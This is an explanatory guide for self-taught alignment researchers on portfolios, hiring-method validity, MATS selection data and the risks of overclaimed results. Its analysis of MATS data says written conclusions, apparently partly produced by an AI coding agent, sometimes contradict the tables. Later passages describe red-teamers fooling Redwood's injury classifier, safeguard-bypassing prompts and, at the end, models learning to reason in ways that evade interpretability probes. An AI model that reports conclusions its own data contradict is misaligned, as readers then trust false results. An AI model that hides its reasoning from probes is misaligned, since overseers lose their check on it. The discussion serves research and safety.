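In the eighth cohort, which had 86 fellows with complete records, the counts explained 4.7% of the variation in mentors' ratings and the human scores explained 16.1%. In the ninth, with 59 fellows, the figures were 6.4% and 18.3%.

Such small groups flatter both methods. Three completely useless predictors would explain about 3.5% of the variation among 86 people on average, and 5.2% among 59. The standard correction, where n is the number of people and p the number of predictors, is:

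adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

For the eighth cohort, this gives:

- Counts: 1 − 0.953 × 85/82 = 0.012, or about 1%
- Human scores: 1 − 0.839 × 85/81 = 0.120, or about 12%

The same calculation for the ninth cohort also gives about 1% for the counts and 12% for the human scores. The analyst also tried all seven predictors together. They explained 20.1% in the eighth cohort and 21.2% in the ninth before the correction, and about 13% and 10% after it. Adding the counts to the human scores therefore improved the prediction slightly in the eighth cohort and made it worse in the ninth.

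The counts covered skills and topics on a résumé, not publications, so the comparison can't show how well the number of papers or posts would have done. The human scores also differ from the counts in both who made the assessment and what they assessed, so a language model asked to judge quality might have done much better than one whose labels the analyst counted. MATS similarly notes that its full rubric for the tenth cohort also scores research and technical skills, and that nobody had applied it to the older applications. MATS treats the result as a hypothesis because the groups were small, and advises against using the counts alone.

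### When volume helps

Doing a lot of work is still a good way to improve. A researcher can find out within hours whether her code runs, but it may take months to learn whether she chose a good question. Ten short projects give her ten chances to see where a choice went wrong. Nanda recommends that beginners who have done a few tiny projects move on to sprints of one or two weeks, and spend an hour or two at the end of each reviewing it. They should then switch to another project unless the last one is going very well. Anyone who follows this advice will abandon a lot of projects, and an employer doesn't need to see most of them.

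Publishing a lot can also help a career. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, says that Nanda once wrote a blog post every day for a month to overcome his perfectionism, and that the posts helped start the field of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda later published unedited three-hour videos of himself reading papers, and one of the videos has 30,000 views.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck. He had entered a tiny field just before it grew quickly, when a newcomer could soon become one of its most experienced people. Today, someone who wrote 30 posts in a month would face far more competition for readers, and we hear less about people who tried this without success.

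Carlini argues that a researcher with good taste who keeps writing papers will eventually write one with exceptionally high impact. Suppose each of this researcher's papers has a 5% chance of such impact. The chance of at least one success in 20 papers is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If poor taste cuts the chance per paper to 0.5%, the chance of a success in 20 papers is only about 10%. A researcher with poor taste would therefore gain more from learning to choose better problems than from writing faster.

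An engineer can do many projects for practice and display one or two. Employers expect a portfolio to contain an applicant's best work, so she isn't misleading anyone by leaving out the rest. But she needs to mention related attempts that affect how much a reader should trust the result. If she tested ten false ideas and accepted any p-value below 0.05, she would have about a 40% chance of at least one apparent success. A sentence such as "This was the fourth of four behaviours I tried to predict, and the first three failed" lets the reader take the earlier failures into account.

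## How well does public work predict performance, compared with degrees, tests and references?

No alignment employer seems to have measured how well portfolios predict performance. To do so, an employer would have to score many applicants' portfolios, hire people without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with the hires' work a year later. Psychologists have done similar research on tests, interviews and schooling in other occupations, and MATS has compared admitted applicants' scores with the ratings their mentors later gave them.

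### Research on hiring in other occupations

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarizes 85 years of studies on 19 ways of choosing employees. It reports each method's average correlation with later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. Work tests, also called work samples, had the highest correlation, at 0.54. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale, had a correlation of 0.51. The correlation for years of education was only 0.10.

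Many of these figures now look too high. An employer can measure job performance only for the people it hires. If it hired them for their test scores, they all scored well, and this narrow range of scores makes the correlation between scores and performance look weaker than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. For example, if an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the adjustment raises the correlation by about 67%.

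Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that researchers had used large adjustments like this where they didn't belong. About 80% of the studies had tested current employees who had been hired in some other way. In that situation the spread of scores usually stays above 90% of the original, so the right adjustment is generally less than 10%.

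The table compares the 1998 estimates with those in a follow-up article by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column shows the chance that the higher-scoring of two random candidates is the better worker, based on the newer estimate where there is one and the older one otherwise. For a correlation r, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assuming that both scores and performance follow a bell curve.

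| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Intelligence test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Reference check | 0.26 | none | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of education | 0.10 | none | 53% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

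Newer studies probably explain the lower estimates for work samples and job knowledge tests. Unlike the others, these two estimates had no excessive adjustment to remove, because Schmidt and Hunter had been unable to adjust them for the narrow range of scores. For intelligence tests, an analysis of 113 studies from this century lowers the estimate further, to 0.23.

These are averages, and some methods vary a lot from one workplace to another. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of correlations fall between 0.18 and 0.66. Work samples have a lower average but vary less, and only a tenth of their correlations should fall below 0.21.

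Even a weak correlation is valuable to an employer that hires few of its applicants. According to Schmidt and Hunter, the gain over random hiring is the correlation, times the average score of the people hired, times the amount by which workers' output varies. An employer that takes the top 10% gets people whose scores average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. In professional jobs, one standard deviation of output is about 48% of what an average worker produces. With a work sample, the gain is therefore

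0.33 × 1.75 × 48% ≈ 28%

With years of education, it is about 8%.

The education figure is based only on years of schooling, across many occupations, so it is weak evidence about whether a doctorate in machine learning helps someone do alignment research. Applicants for the same job also tend to have similar amounts of schooling, which makes any effect of schooling harder to detect.

Some psychologists dispute the lower estimates. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading". They argue that without the adjustment, one method may look better than another only because employers had selected the people in its studies less narrowly. Earlier critics had described cases where the range of scores is narrow even among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agreed that this can happen,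 but only if the employer hired about one applicant in ten or fewer and used a method that correlates above 0.70 with the one under study. They thought few of the studies met both conditions.

Another pair of critics, Ones and Viswesvaran, pointed out that intelligence tests have similar unadjusted correlations in studies of applicants and of existing employees, which suggests that the range of scores is similarly narrowed in both. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's team disputed this inference but admitted that its own loose terminology added to the confusion. The argument is about the size of the correlations, and tests of job skills and structured interviews rank far above years of experience on both the old and new lists.

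### Why a portfolio is not a standard work sample

Psychologists distinguish samples of the work itself from signs, which are traits such as intelligence that should go with good work. Sackett and colleagues found that samples generally predict performance better than signs. Samples are also easier to improve with study and practice, which helps self-taught researchers.

The engineer's probe experiment is a sample in this sense. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell recommended in 1968 that employers first look through a person's experience for examples of the behaviour the job requires, and set a test only if they found none. On that view, an employer should look at her repository before designing a task for her.

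But the 0.33 for work samples comes from tests in which everyone did the same task under the same conditions. The engineer chose a question that suited her, took three weeks, and could have asked anyone for help. Another applicant may have spent four months on his project and met with a mentor every week. If the two projects look equally good, she is probably the stronger candidate, but the employer can't tell from the projects how much time or help each applicant had. In a four-hour work test, both would have the same amount of time and no mentor.

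Applicants also decide what to leave out. If the quality of a person's projects is roughly normally distributed, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than that person's typical project. Someone who shows only the best of ten could therefore look as good as a much more able person who has done only one.

On Schmidt and Hunter's list, the "behavioral consistency" method most resembles reading a portfolio. Applicants describe past achievements that bear on the main demands of the job, and raters score the descriptions on a fixed scale. These scores had a correlation of 0.45 with performance, compared with only 0.11 for the "point method", which awards points for amounts of training and experience. Both methods use an applicant's history, but the better predictor requires somebody to judge what the applicant did. The 0.45 doesn't transfer directly to portfolios,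 because the applicants were all answering the same questions. It also dates from 1998, and the revised list has no newer figure.

An alignment employer could adapt this method by asking each applicant for one project, the hours it took and the names of anyone who helped, then having two people score it separately against the same criteria. Applicants would still have chosen different tasks, but the employer could allow for differences in time and help.

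A long project may also show how a person typically works, which a test can't. Sackett and colleagues distinguish typical performance over months from maximum performance, the best a person can do for a short time under observation. Most people can concentrate for a four-hour test, but fewer will spend an evening looking for duplicate questions that nobody else would have noticed. A change history can show that the engineer did.

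### The MATS analysis and its authorship

The MATS figures come from 31 short, unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026, which used application records from five cohorts to help design the next round of selection. They are on a separate website from MATS's own pages. According to the analyses, "Sanyu" did some of the data labelling, and MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* page describes a person of that name who runs the application process. The MATS overview also refers to "project memory" and lists programming errors from the run, which suggests that an AI coding agent did much of the work.

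The collection is therefore best treated as a working document from inside MATS rather than a finished study. Some of its written conclusions contradict its tables, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

The main measure of performance is the average of mentors' ratings for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, meaning commitment to the programme's aims. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. Fellows who are good at research may also know more about AI safety, but mentors may also let one general impression affect all four ratings (a halo effect). The mentors had also chosen these fellows themselves, so they had a reason to think well of them.

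The average mentor rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, but Ryan Kidd wrote in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that mentor ratings and coding scores had consistently increased. If fellows did improve, mentors may have raised their expectations at the same rate, so it is safer to compare ratings within a cohort than between cohorts.

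### A coding test that predicted admission

In the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, applicants took the same coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared their scores with two later outcomes:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
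| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

The coding test predicted fairly well who got into MATS, probably in part because reviewers could see the scores. Among the fellows MATS admitted, it did not predict whom mentors would rate highly. Each group of fellows is small, but combining the groups gives a correlation of about −0.09 between scores and ratings, with a 95% range from roughly −0.23 to 0.06.

Coding ability may still matter a great deal. Suppose research ability and coding ability contribute equally to a fellow's performance, and MATS admits four people with these scores out of 10:

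- 9 for coding and 5 for research
- 8 for coding and 6 for research
- 6 for coding and 8 for research
- 5 for coding and 9 for research

All four will do equally well, so the coding score will seem to predict nothing. The test would have looked useful if MATS had also admitted the people with 5 for both, whom it rejected. Sackett and colleagues thought such extreme selection was rare in the studies they reviewed. MATS now makes offers to about one applicant in twenty.

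The eighth cohort's ratings fit this explanation. Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for AI safety knowledge and for mission alignment, with a correlation of −0.33 for each. MATS may have admitted some strong programmers who knew less about the field, and some people with the opposite profile. But the pattern was weaker in the seventh cohort and almost absent in the ninth.

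Mentors seem to want people who code well. For the tenth cohort, MATS advanced 14 applicants to the mentors' review because their coding scores were in the top 10%, although their applications had missed the normal standard. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. Nobody had yet rated this cohort's work, so it isn't clear whether the mentors chose well.

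The overview recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The winter 2027 MATS application still includes a coding assessment for the empirical track, though this may be a different test.

### Publication records and the rest of the application

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well several parts of the application together predicted mentors' ratings. For the seventh cohort, the predictors were the coding score, level of education, and the three counts of skills and topics on the applicant's résumé. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, they also included the four scores from human reviewers.

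The predictors had an R² of 0.08 in the seventh cohort, 0.34 in the eighth and 0.26 in the ninth. The written conclusion is that application features explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but two of the three figures are higher than that. The figures are themselves too generous, because the analyst fitted up to nine predictors to between 55 and 67 people and measured the fit on the same people. The standard correction for this gives:

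- Cohort 7 (57 fellows, 5 predictors): −0.01
- Cohort 8 (67 fellows, 9 predictors): 0.23
- Cohort 9 (55 fellows, 9 predictors): 0.12

In the seventh cohort, the predictors did no better than five random numbers would have. In the other two cohorts, the application contained some information about performance. Most of it probably came from the human reviewers' scores, since the résumé counts added little when MATS compared the two directly. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives smaller samples for the seventh and eighth cohorts, 37 and 58, which would lower the corrected figures a little more.

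The overview concludes that selecting people from applications is fundamentally noisy, and this is true in other fields too. Sackett and colleagues looked at every combination of five common selection methods and found an average correlation of 0.47 with job performance, equivalent to an R² of 0.22. Unlike MATS's figures, that figure is adjusted for errors in supervisors' ratings. The eighth cohort was therefore at least as predictable as employees usually are.

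No single feature, including education, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. On this evidence, a mentor can't assume that a fellow with more schooling will do better. However, the comparison covers only people who got in, and those admitted without a doctorate presumably had other strengths.

The overview calls reviewers' scores for publication record the most consistent signal and recommends keeping them. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because only two cohorts had the scores, and for mentors' ratings the detailed analysis singles out research independence instead.

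Publication record did better at predicting later publications. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* used fellows' applications to predict whether they would publish at least one paper after the programme. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 in each of four cohorts. In the two cohorts with reviewers' scores, publication record contributed more to the prediction than any other feature.

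People who have published before are presumably more likely to publish again, but these AUCs are weak evidence of it. The eighth cohort's AUC is based on 21 people, ten of whom had published, and up to nine predictors. In a linear model, nine random predictors would on average account for 9/20, or 45%, of the variation among 21 people. By a rough calculation, random predictors would have produced an AUC of about 0.7 or higher in each of the four cohorts. MATS warns that the results would probably be lower for people outside the sample. A proper test would fit the formula to one cohort and try it on the next.

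The ninth cohort also provides limited evidence, because its fellows had had only about six months to publish. By then, 13 of 87 had done so, and some may have been finishing papers they had started before applying.

A publication record usually means papers, which is the larger problem for our engineer. A reviewer may have given a self-taught researcher with two good posts a much lower score than a doctoral student with three conference papers. MATS has no separate figures for forum posts or repositories, so the analysis can't show whether they predict performance.

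### What references predicted

MATS tells applicants that strong, specific references from known researchers or other reputable professionals are significant signals of fit. For the tenth cohort, an AI system sorted referees by type of organization. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization, and 7.2% of everyone else. The gap was smaller for referees who were academics in AI or machine learning. Mentors ranked 11.3% of applicants with such a referee and 7.1% of those without one.

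Factors other than what the referees wrote explain some of this gap. People with a referee in AI safety have usually worked in the field, so they also have relevant experience. The comparison also includes applicants who dropped out or failed early, many of whom had no references on file. Mentors ranked only three of the 412 people with no references. Among empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors' review, having an AI safety referee predicted selection with an AUC of just 0.57.

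The table only partly supports the written conclusion that government and industry references "skew negative". Applicants with government referees did better than those without (12.2% against 8.3%), and so did applicants with referees in the AI industry. Only applicants with referees from other industries did worse.

MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* checked whether referees also predicted performance, using the ninth cohort. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. The gap could easily be due to chance. Once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve the prediction.

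Fellows with academic referees in AI had lower ratings than the others, 7.18 against 7.67. This fits hiring managers' complaint that professors praise everyone, but with 86 fellows and seven types of referee to compare, the gap could also be due to chance.

These results don't contradict the employers who rely heavily on a trusted colleague's opinion. MATS recorded where each referee worked, but not how well the referee knew the applicant or what the reference said, so a lukewarm letter from an AI safety organization counted the same as an enthusiastic one. MATS would have to score the letters to test the employers' view.

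### Set tasks compared with application scores

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports how well a composite score, which a language model derived from the tenth cohort's written applications, predicted which empirical-track applicants mentors ranked. The AUC was 0.82, but most of that is circular because applicants with low scores never reached the mentors. Among those who did, the AUC was 0.68.

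Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one stream and set a five-hour research engineering task, which 87 people completed. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and scores on this outside task. The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but with so few people neither figure is clearly different from zero.

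The 95% range for the composite's correlation runs from −0.17 to 0.26. That excludes a strong relationship among these 87 applicants, but they had already passed several rounds of selection, so their composite scores were similar. The correlation would probably be higher among all applicants. The task also isn't the job itself, so if it disagrees with the composite, either one could be the better guide to research ability.

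The task, which took five hours of new work, mattered more to the outcome for these 87 applicants than what they had written in their applications. The six people the stream made offers to averaged 31.8 on the task, and the 80 it rejected afterwards averaged 22.2. Their composite scores were much closer, at 2.87 and 2.72.

The test of research taste also seems to have measured something that the written application did not. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports a correlation of only 0.03 between the test and the composite. Mentors ranked 47% of the people whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did, with an AUC of 0.63. Many of the streams had asked for the test, so mentors may have used its results in their rankings.

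Replying to Marius Hobbhahn's advice for job applicants, Neel Nanda wrote that the difference between what he learned from a ten-hour work task and from a CV alone was "like night and day". He accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper and turned down others who looked good. He had screened a lot of CVs and thought the process was very noisy and tended to favour credentials.

Nanda compared the task with a CV, not with a published project, which he might have found much more informative. He also judged the task himself and gave no figures on how the people he chose performed. But his choices differ from MATS's. Of 23 people he had trained who also went through the general selection for the tenth cohort, 14 failed at the stage that used the composite. Streams still ranked eight of those 14 (57%), almost the same share as among the nine who passed. Streams ranked none of the 892 other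 empirical-track applicants who failed at that stage.

The eight may owe their success to Nanda's own parallel selection process. If so, the audit shows that two ways of judging people disagreed, but not which was right. Its written account also contains the impossible claim that the trainees' average score of 2.12 was clearly below a cutoff of 0.00. The 14 did score lower than the nine who passed, who averaged 2.87.

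An applicant with good work but a weak CV should look for openings that include a task. A task takes her hours rather than months, and the employer knows the conditions under which she did it. Marking takes time, though, so many employers set a task only after reading the applications.

### Where a degree is still required

Some employers, universities and governments require a degree, so it can decide an application even if it predicts little about performance. Few alignment employers have strict degree requirements. Goodfire and Anthropic, for example, ask for degrees but accept an equivalent background. The winter 2027 application for MATS lists no degree requirement, but it includes a reasoning test that resembles a short intelligence test, with numerical, probabilistic and spatial problems.

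Visa rules are less flexible. For an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, the job must require at least a bachelor's degree in a related subject, and the worker must have that degree or its equivalent. Three years of relevant work usually count as one year of university, so someone without a degree needs twelve years' experience to replace a four-year course. Our engineer, with six years in web development, would have half of that.

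The US O-1A visa, for people with extraordinary ability, doesn't require a degree. Applicants without a major international award must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include scholarly articles and original contributions of major significance. A well-cited paper could help with both. A forum post would be much harder to present to an immigration officer who doesn't know the forum. The European Union's Blue Card normally requires a higher-education qualification, but some IT specialists can qualify with three years of relevant experience in the past seven.

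Doctoral programmes almost always require an earlier degree. American universities generally ask for a bachelor's degree, British ones for a good honours degree, and many in continental Europe for a master's. A strong preprint may persuade a professor to supervise someone, but the professor often can't waive the university's rules. An engineer with a degree in another subject is better placed than one who left university without a degree, because she can meet the formal requirement and use her published work to show that she knows the field.

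Government posts can be even stricter about degrees, and many also have citizenship and clearance rules. The US federal standard for computer scientists has long required a bachelor's degree with at least 30 semester hours in mathematics, statistics and computer science, half of them in mathematics or statistics, and experience can't replace it. The separate standard for federal IT specialists does accept experience, so the engineer might qualify for an IT specialist post but not a computer scientist post.

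## What are the risks of posting weak or overclaimed results?

Suppose the engineer publishes her probe experiment and the post is weak. Her result may be minor but accurately described. She may have made a mistake, such as leaving the same question in the training and test data. Or her numbers may be correct, but she promises a lie detector for AI in the title. The minor result does the least harm, though newcomers may fear all three equally. It takes readers only a few minutes, while an error can mislead them until somebody finds it. An exaggerated claim also gives them a reason to doubt her next post.

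### How readers and employers react

Nobody seems to have measured how much a weak post hurts an applicant. Available accounts suggest that readers mostly ignore modest work. Joseph Bloom's early posts weren't popular, but funders kept supporting him. Neel Nanda writes that an unmentored first project probably won't produce good research, so he is unlikely to hold a small project against its author.

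Readers also seem to forgive errors that authors correct themselves, at least in the two cases described below. There is less evidence about how readers react when someone else finds the error and the author says nothing.

Employers object most to exaggeration. After interviewing applicants, Marius Hobbhahn wrote that expertise was much harder to fake than he had thought. Interviewers can quickly find the limit of an applicant's knowledge with a good question, and they have far more practice at interviews than applicants do. He expected them to notice overselling quickly, and thought most employers see dishonesty as a serious warning sign, AI safety organizations probably more than others. But he could count only the exaggerations he noticed, because an applicant who fooled him would have looked strong.

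An applicant may also believe her own exaggeration. If she tells an interviewer that her probe detects dishonesty, and has never considered that it might be detecting obscure topics, the interviewer will probably doubt her judgement rather than her honesty, which could be just as damaging for a research job.

Nanda says people often make the mistake of grasping for a positive result because they think nothing else is worth sharing. He respects careful negative results and thinks poorly of exaggerated results.

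### How small projects end up claiming too much

One common cause is trying many things and reporting the best. Suppose the engineer tests 20 ideas, all of them false, and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a candidate runs 20 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and there are no real effects, she will more likely than not have at least one false positive to post. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the chance of any false positive falls to about 5%.

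The calculation changes if the 20 tests are probes on 20 layers of one model. Each layer usually changes the numbers it receives by a fairly small amount, so the numbers at layer 11 are mostly those from layer 10. The engineer also uses the same questions at every layer. If a chance pattern in those questions helps the probe at layer 10, it will probably help at layers 9 and 11 too.

If the 20 layers behave like five independent groups of four identical tests, the chance of at least one false positive falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But the 20 tests still produce one false positive on average, so false positives come in groups of four or more. A graph showing success at four layers in a row looks far more convincing than a single success, although all four may reflect the same chance result.

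She can allow for this by randomly shuffling the labels that record whether the model agreed, repeating the whole search over layers, and keeping the best score. If she does this 1,000 times and only ten of the shuffled searches match her real result, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Running many tests without correcting for their number can also produce a good score. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise on an untrained language model with random weights. With 300 sentences from film reviews as input, an uncorrected search found parts of the model whose activity correlated with whether a review was positive.

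A correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the random model also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, probably because even a random network passes along information about the words it receives. The engineer could check for this by training her probe on a randomized copy of her model. If it scored 76% on that copy, only five points of the 81% it scored on the original would depend on what the model had learned.

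People who search thousands of a model's features can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a method for this and suggests that researchers could report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". This wording is slightly too strong because the 10% is an average over many repetitions of the analysis, so any one list of 129 could contain 20 false positives.

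People also overclaim when they describe a correlation as a cause, as the engineer would if she wrote that the model uses the information her probe finds. Even a test that changes the model's activity can mislead. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe work in which researchers changed activity along the direction they thought represented a feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. But changing an unrelated direction had the same effect.

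Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, some of them very well known. In five, the researchers used a measure of how well their explanation performed to support a causal claim, without separately stating the assumptions the claim required. In three more, they partly did this. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the two people who checked this larger group saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they were unlikely to find one. Still, a beginner who copies the style of famous papers may also make causal claims without stating the assumptions behind them.

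Small projects often use one model and one set of prompts, because each addition takes time and money. The engineer's advantage nearly disappeared on her second model. Professionals have similar problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that nobody could compare them properly because their methods differed.

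Many people read only a write-up's title, which the author often writes last. "A probe predicts when one small model will accept a wrong answer" is duller than "Language models know when they are flattering you", but an engineer can defend it in an interview.

### A result that disappeared

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels spent a two-week sprint in Nanda's MATS stream investigating whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tools Bloom worked on, could improve probes. An SAE probe bases its prediction on a few of the autoencoder's features, which people can often interpret, instead of on the model's raw activity.

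In their first post, Kantamneni and Engels compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on more than 60 classification tasks. With varying amounts of training data, SAE probes beat the best ordinary method 27% of the time, and 35% of the time when data were scarce. The probes also did well when many training labels were wrong. Kantamneni and Engels said plainly that ordinary methods usually won, but concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's toolkit.

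A few months later they withdrew that conclusion. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) describes a larger study with 113 tasks and a stricter test. For each task, they chose the best ordinary method using one set of data, then measured its performance on another. They repeated this with SAE probes among the options to see whether having them available improved the results. SAE probes gave no advantage with scarce data, wrong labels, unbalanced classes or test data that differed from the training data.

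One problem was that Kantamneni and Engels had been taking the higher of the two methods' test scores. Suppose two methods are equally good, with a true AUC of 0.80, and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.02. The higher of the two scores will average about 0.81, so adding a method that contributes nothing will seem to help. When they had to choose a method before seeing the test scores, they couldn't reliably tell which would score higher.

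Weak baselines also inflated the results. When the SAE probes could use every token in a text rather than only the last, their win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Against an ordinary probe that could use the whole text, the win rate fell to 8.7%, so about 60% of the improvement had come from the unequal comparison.

Kantamneni and Engels had also been excited to find that an SAE feature could reveal mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. Ordinary probes turned out to find the same kinds of problem, though less conveniently. The researchers admitted that they had wanted SAEs to perform better, and that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they looked for a stronger baseline.

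They put a notice at the top of the first post saying that their results were now much more negative, and changed its title but left the old one visible. The negative result became *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A Google DeepMind team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) cited it when explaining why they had become less excited about research on improving SAEs. Nanda and Rajamanoharan belonged to both groups, so the DeepMind team's assessment wasn't entirely independent.

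Readers' objections were technical. One commenter under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison, and that people mainly want SAEs for discovering things they didn't know to look for. The commenter also thought testing only one layer was unfair. The person who replied agreed that using one layer might favour ordinary probes a little, but doubted that it made much difference.

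### A post that was too positive

Redwood Research's correction concerned the tone of its post more than the numbers. In 2022 its researchers trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which someone was injured. They used adversarial training, repeatedly looking for examples that fooled the classifier and training it on them. They described this in their post as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals.

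The same post reported that people using Redwood's attack tools needed 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, up from 13 minutes before the adversarial training. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked in the comments whether the project had worked, since he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude rather than a doubling.

That September, Daniel Ziegler of Redwood, writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, said the team had fallen well short of its aim and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. Ziegler also didn't claim a clean negative result, because poor training choices could explain the failure. The team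 added a note to the original post.

Habryka later praised the follow-up in LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2022, saying it made him hopeful that people who overstated something could say "oops", learn and move on. He believed Redwood hadn't made a similar error since. He had commented on a draft of the correction, so he wasn't a detached judge. Another reader thought dmz had overcorrected and was being unfair to the project.

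In both cases, the researchers already had support from a respected organization or mentor, and they announced the problem themselves. A self-taught researcher who corrects a first post might get a less favorable response, or none. But neither case gives her a reason to hide a mistake.

### Readers who build on a false result

If ten people each spend two weeks extending a false result, they lose 20 weeks of work in total. An unknown author's first post rarely prompts that much follow-up work. A preprint with a famous co-author may prompt more, which is a reason to check it more carefully.

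False confidence can also affect decisions about AI systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that as companies and regulators begin to use interpretability in safety audits, an unstable result from a single analysis could make them too confident that a model is safe. If a company relied on the engineer's probe to catch flattery because of her write-up's title, it might stop looking for a method that worked.

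### Results that may be dangerous to publish

A correct result can also be harmful. A post containing prompts that reliably bypass a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to misuse the model. The engineer could report the prompts privately to the model's developer, then publish a description of the weakness that leaves them out.

Researchers disagree more about work that might help companies build more powerful AI. Some worry that interpretability research helps people improve a network as well as understand it. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found few past cases in which interpretability had led to more capable models. They warned that this might only show how little the field understood so far, since better tools would probably help with both safety and capabilities. They recommended publishing most work widely, but first showing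 anything that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people.

H3, a new language model design that drew on interpretability research, helped prompt their post. Chan later wrote in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction, and that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks don't last.

A common argument for openness is that capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers. If ten people work on capabilities for each person working on safety, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would add only 10% to that workforce. Secrecy that halved the speed of safety research would be a much larger loss. This argument assumes that researchers contribute fairly equally, but one important discovery could matter more than hundreds of ordinary papers. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought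 that a few publishing decisions would have most of the impact, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

The people they consulted gave very different advice. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted a large interpretability community that shared its work only among its members. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thought it was often better not to do work that was too risky to publish. Nanda thought newcomers worried about this far too much, since an unmentored first project was very unlikely to produce a real advance in capabilities.

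By early 2026 the argument had extended from publishing interpretability research to using it in training. In February, Goodfire's *Intentional Design* (2026) proposed using interpretability to shape what models learn. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a question on LessWrong, raised the main objection. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects bad reasoning, the model may learn to reason in ways the probe can't detect, and the developers would then lose a means of checking it. Goodfire's method may avoid this by splitting each training update into meaningful parts and choosing which to apply, but the questioner wasn't sure.

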